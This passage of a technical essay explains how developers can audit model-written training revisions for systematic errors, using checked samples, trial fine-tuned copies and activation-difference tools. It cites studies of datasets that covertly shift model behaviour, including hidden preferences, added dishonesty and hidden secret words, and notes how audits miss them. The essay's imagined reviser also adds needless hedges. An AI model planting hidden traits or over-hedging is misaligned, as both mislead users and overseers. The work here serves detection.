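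The people's count alone would have given 22%, so the model's 10,000 extra verdicts changed the estimate little. Whether they made it more precise depends on how often the model and the people disagree. If the model wrongly flagged 33 revisions and missed 6, the standard error falls from 2.4 points to 2.1, as if people had checked about 400 revisions instead of 300. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) also found that two such corrections did better on average than a small set of expert labels alone.

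*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit to this gain. According to Kohli's summary, no correction can save more than half of the human labels when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates. This limit applies to a reviser that judges its own revisions. Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings in practice.

A human-checked sample can reveal the shared shift, but not which of the unchecked revisions are wrong. When Fortuna and Bertalanič used questions with known answers to correct the estimates for other questions, they removed the overall bias but left the question-specific errors almost unchanged. If the same sample is large enough to train the classifier in the fourth test, it may also reveal errors that are predictable from the prompt.

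Ten checked examples can be enough for a narrow decision, such as whether correcting a judge for a suspected bias would help. Xu and colleagues used small sets of trusted answers to make this decision. With ten or more answers, they approved no harmful corrections in 6,000 trials, although the true rate could still be as high as 6%. Finding rare faults takes far more examples. If people check 300 random revisions and don't find a particular fault, it could still be in about 1% of the dataset.

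The sample that people check has to include revisions on which the models agree. All nine of Kohli's judges gave the same verdict on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those verdicts differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. A developer who sent people only the items on which the judges disagreed, to save effort, would have missed all 29. Some of these items were ambiguous, so not every difference is a clear mistake.

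## Fine-tuning a trial student to see what it learns

Tests on the revisions can show that a reviser's errors are systematic, but not whether a student will learn them. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) argues that two weak supervisors with errors of the same size can differ in how useful they are to the same stronger student, because only the part of the error that the student can reproduce affects it.

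Readers are also poor at predicting what a dataset will teach. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated search to find small, ordinary-looking datasets that change a model's behaviour on other subjects. For example, a model trained on one set of everyday questions and answers responded to criticism with repetitive apologies. Machine-learning researchers then read some of the datasets and chose which of eight behaviours each would cause. In 63% of trials they chose a behaviour that the dataset did cause, compared with 50% for guessing. A recent GPT model did so in 86% of trials, but it chose the behaviour that the search had targeted in only 57%.

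The search favoured datasets with unexpected effects, so ordinary revisions should be easier to judge. But Ye and colleagues also cite a real case in which examples meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills made it more dishonest, which was discovered only after release. In *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found anything suspicious in a dataset that made a model name Ronald Reagan as its favourite leader 98% of the time, up from 9%.

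### Three copies of one model

A more direct test is to train a student and see what it does. The developer fine-tunes three copies of the same base model on the same prompts, with different answers:

- the revisions as the reviser wrote them,
- corrected revisions, in which an editor has repaired the faults and changed nothing else, and
- a scattered control, made by inserting equally many faults of the same size into the corrected revisions, on random prompts and in random directions.

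The corrected copy shows what the student would have learned without the faults. The developer needs it to tell a fault from an intended change. *Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection* (2026) proves a version of this. If the trusted data doesn't cover some relevant feature of a task, a developer can't use model-written labels alone to tell a correct pattern from a systematic error. The scattered control shows how much harm the same number of errors does when they have no pattern.

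The editor should repair faulty revisions, not delete them. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) warn in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* that filtering out wrong labels can lower the quality of the remaining questions and weaken the student on hard ones. A model that does the editing may also add its own habits. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reading the Finetuning Prior* a data-writing model that repeatedly used one fictional persona. The fine-tuned model picked up the persona, and the researchers recovered it from that model's output probabilities. If a model edits two of the datasets, it should therefore make a similar number of harmless wording changes to the third.

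The copies should share the planned student's base model and training method, since both affected how well hidden preferences passed from teacher to student in the subliminal learning experiments. The developer also needs to test the base model before training and repeat each run with several random seeds. When Khan and Misri trained their classifier twice on 564 examples, its accuracy differed by 2.3 percentage points between seeds. Some of the datasets that Ye and colleagues found didn't reproduce their side effect on retraining.

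### Mistakes in common with the reviser

For the first comparison, the reviser also writes revisions for a set of held-out prompts, and nobody trains on them. The developer checks whether the student makes the same mistakes there. Some overlap will occur by chance. If the reviser is right with probability *a*ᵣ and the student with probability *a*ₛ, and their errors are independent, both will be right or both wrong at a rate of

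$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_r a_s + (1-a_r)(1-a_s)$$

Two models that are each right 95% of the time would agree in this sense on 90.5% of questions, as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out in a study of vision models. *Error consistency* removes the part that accuracy alone predicts:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where *c*ₒᵦₛ is the observed rate. Suppose, in an invented example, that the reviser gets 200 of 1,000 held-out prompts wrong and the student gets 220 wrong. Chance predicts 44 prompts on which both fail. If both fail on 110, κ is 0.40.

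That doesn't yet show that the student learned anything from the reviser's errors. Some prompts are hard for every model, and the student and reviser probably share a base model. The scattered control accounts for both. If the control student also gets 220 wrong, and 90 of those coincide with the reviser's errors, its κ is already 0.28.

Another weakness of error consistency is that it counts two different wrong answers as agreement, as *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) points out. The developer should also count identical wrong answers. Suppose the student trained on the revisions repeats 66 of the reviser's 200 wrong answers, and the control student repeats 36. The extra 30 are the best estimate of what the student learned from the pattern in the errors.

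For a fault measured by amount, such as excess hedges, the developer can compare the average excess in each copy's answers, overall and by topic.

### Whether more data closes the gap

The second comparison repeats the training on datasets of different sizes, each contained in the next. Khan and Misri summarise how a model's error rate falls with more data by a curve of the form

$$\text{err}(N) = e_\infty + a N^{-b}$$

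The constant *e*∞ is the error rate that would remain with unlimited data. Systematic errors raise *e*∞. Random errors don't change it, but they make the error rate fall more slowly as data is added. Randomly flipping between two answers at rate *r* multiplies the data needed by 1/(1 − 2*r*)², as *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) also finds, and therefore multiplies *a* by (1 − 2*r*)⁻²ᵇ.

The table below is an invented example in which *b* is one half, the flip rate is 20%, and the floor for corrected data is 5%. The systematic error adds 6 points to the floor.

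| Examples | Corrected | Random errors | Systematic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13.0% | 18.3% | 19.0% |
| 4,000 | 9.0% | 11.7% | 15.0% |
| 16,000 | 7.0% | 8.3% | 13.0% |
| 64,000 | 6.0% | 6.7% | 12.0% |

At 1,000 examples, random and systematic errors harm the student almost equally, so someone who runs a trial at only one size could easily mistake one kind for the other. The gap between the student trained on random errors and the one trained on corrected data then halves with each fourfold increase in data, from 5.3 points to 2.7 at 4,000 examples and 1.3 at 16,000. With systematic errors, the gap stays at 6 points.

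*Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Li and Zou, 2026) proves that such a floor exists in a simple setting. A share *p* of the examples comes from a teacher that is consistently wrong by δ, and the rest are accurate apart from random noise. As the dataset grows, the effects of noise and the random mixing of the two sources shrink towards zero, but an excess error of order *p*²δ² remains. Halving the share of flawed examples would therefore cut the floor to about a quarter. Fine-tuning a language model is far more complicated than linear regression, so the exact relationship may not carry over.

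If the student samples at temperature 1, random errors will appear to leave a floor on its error rate, as systematic errors do. The developer should therefore score right and wrong answers using greedy decoding or the most common of several samples. An average over samples is enough for measuring hedges.

A fitted curve is also an unreliable way to find the error floor. Khan and Misri's fit put the highest attainable accuracy between 97.8% and 100%, although a second model agreed with only about 97% of the test answers. Smaller datasets also give fewer training updates over the same number of passes, with 12 for Khan and Misri's smallest set and 160 for their full one. Comparing the three copies at the same size avoids most of these problems.

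### Agreement later in training

The developer can save each student after every pass through the data and measure how often it repeats the reviser's wrong answers on both training and held-out prompts. These invented figures show the expected pattern.

| Passes | Random errors, training prompts | Random errors, held-out prompts | Systematic errors, training prompts | Systematic errors, held-out prompts |
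|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 5% | 30% | 25% |
| 4 | 40% | 5% | 65% | 40% |
| 16 | 95% | 5% | 98% | 45% |

Growing agreement on the training prompts may be only memorisation, but growing agreement on held-out prompts means that the student has learned something it can apply elsewhere. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) tested this distinction in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, using small networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits from partly random labels. The networks' predictions came to depend on the particular wrong labels in the training set, but the same measure of dependence stayed near zero on held-out images with freshly drawn wrong labels.

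They also correct for chance matches. If a student repeats 30% of the wrong answers, but 6% would match by chance, the corrected share is (0.30 − 0.06)/(1 − 0.06), or 26%.

The point in training at which a student starts to copy errors is less informative on its own. Burns and colleagues' students often improved before they began to copy a weak model's errors, and *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) derives a similar order for a simple type of network, in which the student learns the target first and the teacher's random variation later. Stopping in between helps, but no stopping point lets the student recover what the teacher could not represent. In Liu and Lu's study, however, the arithmetic networks fitted the wrong answers before the right ones, and the gap was larger when there were fewer wrong answers. A late rise in agreement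 with the errors is therefore consistent with both random and systematic errors, and an early rise doesn't prove that an error is systematic.

### Faults on unrelated prompts

A student may carry a habit into subjects that the revisions never covered, so some test prompts should come from outside the pipeline. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that resembles a false correction. Asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. The researchers argue that models learn such habits from accidental links in their training data between the form of a question and the type of answer.

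A fixed list of test prompts will miss any fault that none of the prompts triggers. Murray and colleagues therefore built a search tool that starts from a description of a fault. One language model writes prompts that combine features such as a technical subject or a demand for a one-word answer, and another scores the tested model's replies. The next round favours features from the prompts that scored highest. The search returned 75 prompts for each model. Haiku 4.5 responded with an unwarranted contradiction to 52% of its prompts, and Tulu 3 to 85%.

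The tool selected prompts that cause trouble, so those percentages don't apply to ordinary use. A developer should run the same search on the corrected copy, since a long enough search will probably find faults in any model. The tool also needs a description of the fault, so it can't search for one that nobody has thought of.

### Reading the change from activations

Some methods look for the effects of fine-tuning inside the model, without a prompt that elicits them. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran a base model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 pieces of unrelated text and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. They found the words this average most resembled, then added a scaled-up version of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered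 ordinary requests. With this addition, a model that had picked up a preference for cats from number sequences mentioned a "cozy cat coffee" when asked for a joke about a barista.

The researchers gave these activation results to a GPT-5 agent, which could also ask each model five questions. It identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. An agent without the activation results did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

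All 33 models were trained on narrow data, and the method worked much less well on broader data. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the subject. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. The researchers think the trace comes from an idea common to all the training examples. Revisions on many topics might therefore leave no readable subject, but a disclaimer in every answer might still leave a trace. Comparing the student with the corrected copy instead of the base model should help, because much of what both learned would cancel out.

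Finding nothing wrong with a model is weak evidence that it is sound. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used several training methods to give models harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines in any military context. They matched the models on how often the habit appeared, but four activation-based methods could detect it much more easily in some models than in others. It was generally much harder to detect in models that had learned it from another model's answers. Self-revision also trains on a model's answers, although this study deliberately used teachers and students with different base models.

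Related tools have similar gaps. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two models' token probabilities instead of their activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) turns activation differences into sentences, and could name the secret word that most of its test models had learned to hide. It leaves the study of models fine-tuned with broad or unknown aims to future work.

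*From Data to Behavior* tests a way to predict what a model will learn from a dataset without training it. Wang, Xu and colleagues average the model's activations over the training examples and add the result to the untrained model's activations while it answers test questions. For one dataset, this predicted that the model would name the panda as its favourite animal 25.8% of the time, up from 13.4%, and the rate after training was 30.0%. For Reagan, the predicted rate was 22.0%, but the rate after training was 98.4%. For New York City, the method predicted a rise from 75.8% to 83.0%, but training cut the rate to 3.4%. The researchers also reported the best result from a range of strengths for the added signal, and it is harder to choose the strength before the outcome is known. The method took about 7 minutes on the panda data, compared with 42 minutes for training, so it may help a developer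 decide what to test first, but it can't replace training a trial student.

### Cost and scale

A trial with three copies, two dataset sizes and three seeds takes 18 runs. Each run took 42 minutes for a 14-billion-parameter model in that study, so 18 would take about 13 hours on one processor. Correcting 4,000 revisions by hand would take far longer, 200 hours at three minutes each, although software can correct some faults, such as wrong sums.

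A developer whose final student is very large may want to run the trial on a smaller one. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) distinguishes three substitutions that can mislead: a smaller model, a different treatment and a different outcome measure. Ye and colleagues used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to find all their datasets, then trained five other models with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters. In all five, 72% of the datasets had the same side effect. The share was 84% for side effects that the AI auditors had predicted and 53% for those that none of them had. A trial on a small student is therefore least reliable for the faults that someone reading the data would also miss.

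Model size can change the result in either direction. Li and Zou show that larger models may suffer more from a consistently wrong teacher. In the experiments with corrupted answers, larger models were better at learning to contradict the request. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that changes in training data affected models with 57 million and 760 million parameters in similar ways, though the degree of similarity depended on the test.

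The training settings can also affect the result. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that slightly increasing the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, reversed the ranking of two datasets. With a very low rate, a 125-million-parameter model ranked 23 datasets almost exactly as a carefully tuned 1-billion-parameter model did. But they compared pretraining datasets by the trained models' loss. In a fine-tuning trial, such a low rate might change the student's behaviour too little for a fault to show. *TuneAhead* (2026) uses short runs and statistics about the data to predict performance after fine-tuning, but it doesn't assess factuality or safety.

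### An audit of an imagined pipeline

Suppose a company's assistant answers questions from small businesses about invoices. A model told to protect the company from complaints has revised 16,000 of these answers. Every answer includes a total. A reader has noticed needless hedges and wrong totals. All the figures in this audit are invented.

The developer first revises 300 drafts five times each. The revisions have 0.8 surplus hedges on average, with a standard error of 0.07 and an intraclass correlation of 0.33. Wrong totals appear in 300 of the 1,500 revisions. If each revision had an independent 20% chance of a wrong total, about 79 drafts would get two or more, and the actual number is 83. The reviser therefore over-hedges on some drafts more than others, but its arithmetic errors seem to be independent across revisions.

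The developer next tests whether the errors have a consistent direction and whether they are predictable. In a sample of one revision per draft, 150 revisions have more hedges than their drafts and 40 have fewer, which gives a *z* of 8.0. Questions that mention tax make up a quarter of the prompts, and their revisions average 1.7 surplus hedges, compared with 0.5 for the rest. With a neutral instruction, the average surplus falls from 0.8 to 0.2. Of the wrong totals, 156 are too high and 144 too low, which gives a *z* of 0.7. The developer can't use word counts or a probe to predict which prompts will get a wrong total, or whether it will be too high or too low.

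The developer then corrects 4,000 revisions and builds the scattered control. They train the three copies on 1,000 and 4,000 examples, with three seeds each. Before training, the base model has 0.2 surplus hedges per answer and gets 12% of totals wrong. The table gives averages on 5,000 held-out prompts, with hedges measured on sampled answers and totals on greedily decoded ones.

| Training data | Surplus hedges, 1,000 examples | Surplus hedges, 4,000 examples | Wrong totals, 1,000 examples | Wrong totals, 4,000 examples |
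|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected revisions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.0% | 5.0% |
| Scattered control | 0.1 | 0.0 | 9.6% | 6.3% |
| Revisions | 0.7 | 0.8 | 9.5% | 6.4% |

The student trained on 4,000 revisions hedges as much as its training data, so it has learned the fault without amplifying it. It has also learned the pattern of hedging more on tax questions, with 1.6 surplus hedges on those and 0.5 on others. On questions about cooking and travel, it has 0.3 surplus hedges, while the corrected copy has none.

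For wrong totals, the student does about as well as the control, and its gap from the corrected copy shrinks from 2.5 points to 1.4. After several more training passes, it repeats 60% of the wrong totals on its training prompts. On held-out prompts, it gives the reviser's wrong total in 3% of the cases where the reviser errs, no more often than the control does.

The hedging is therefore systematic and the arithmetic slips are random. Training on all 16,000 revisions, or adding new prompts with new revisions, should narrow the gap in arithmetic further, and checking the totals with software would remove the slips. The assistant should also use greedy decoding for its totals. More revisions of the same kind would only teach the surplus hedging more exactly, so the company has to change the reviser's instruction and write the revisions again, or remove the needless hedges from the existing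 ones. If it can correct only some of them, it could train on the uncorrected revisions first and finish with the corrected ones. Li and Zou prove that, in their linear model, this order avoids the error floor that mixing the two would leave.
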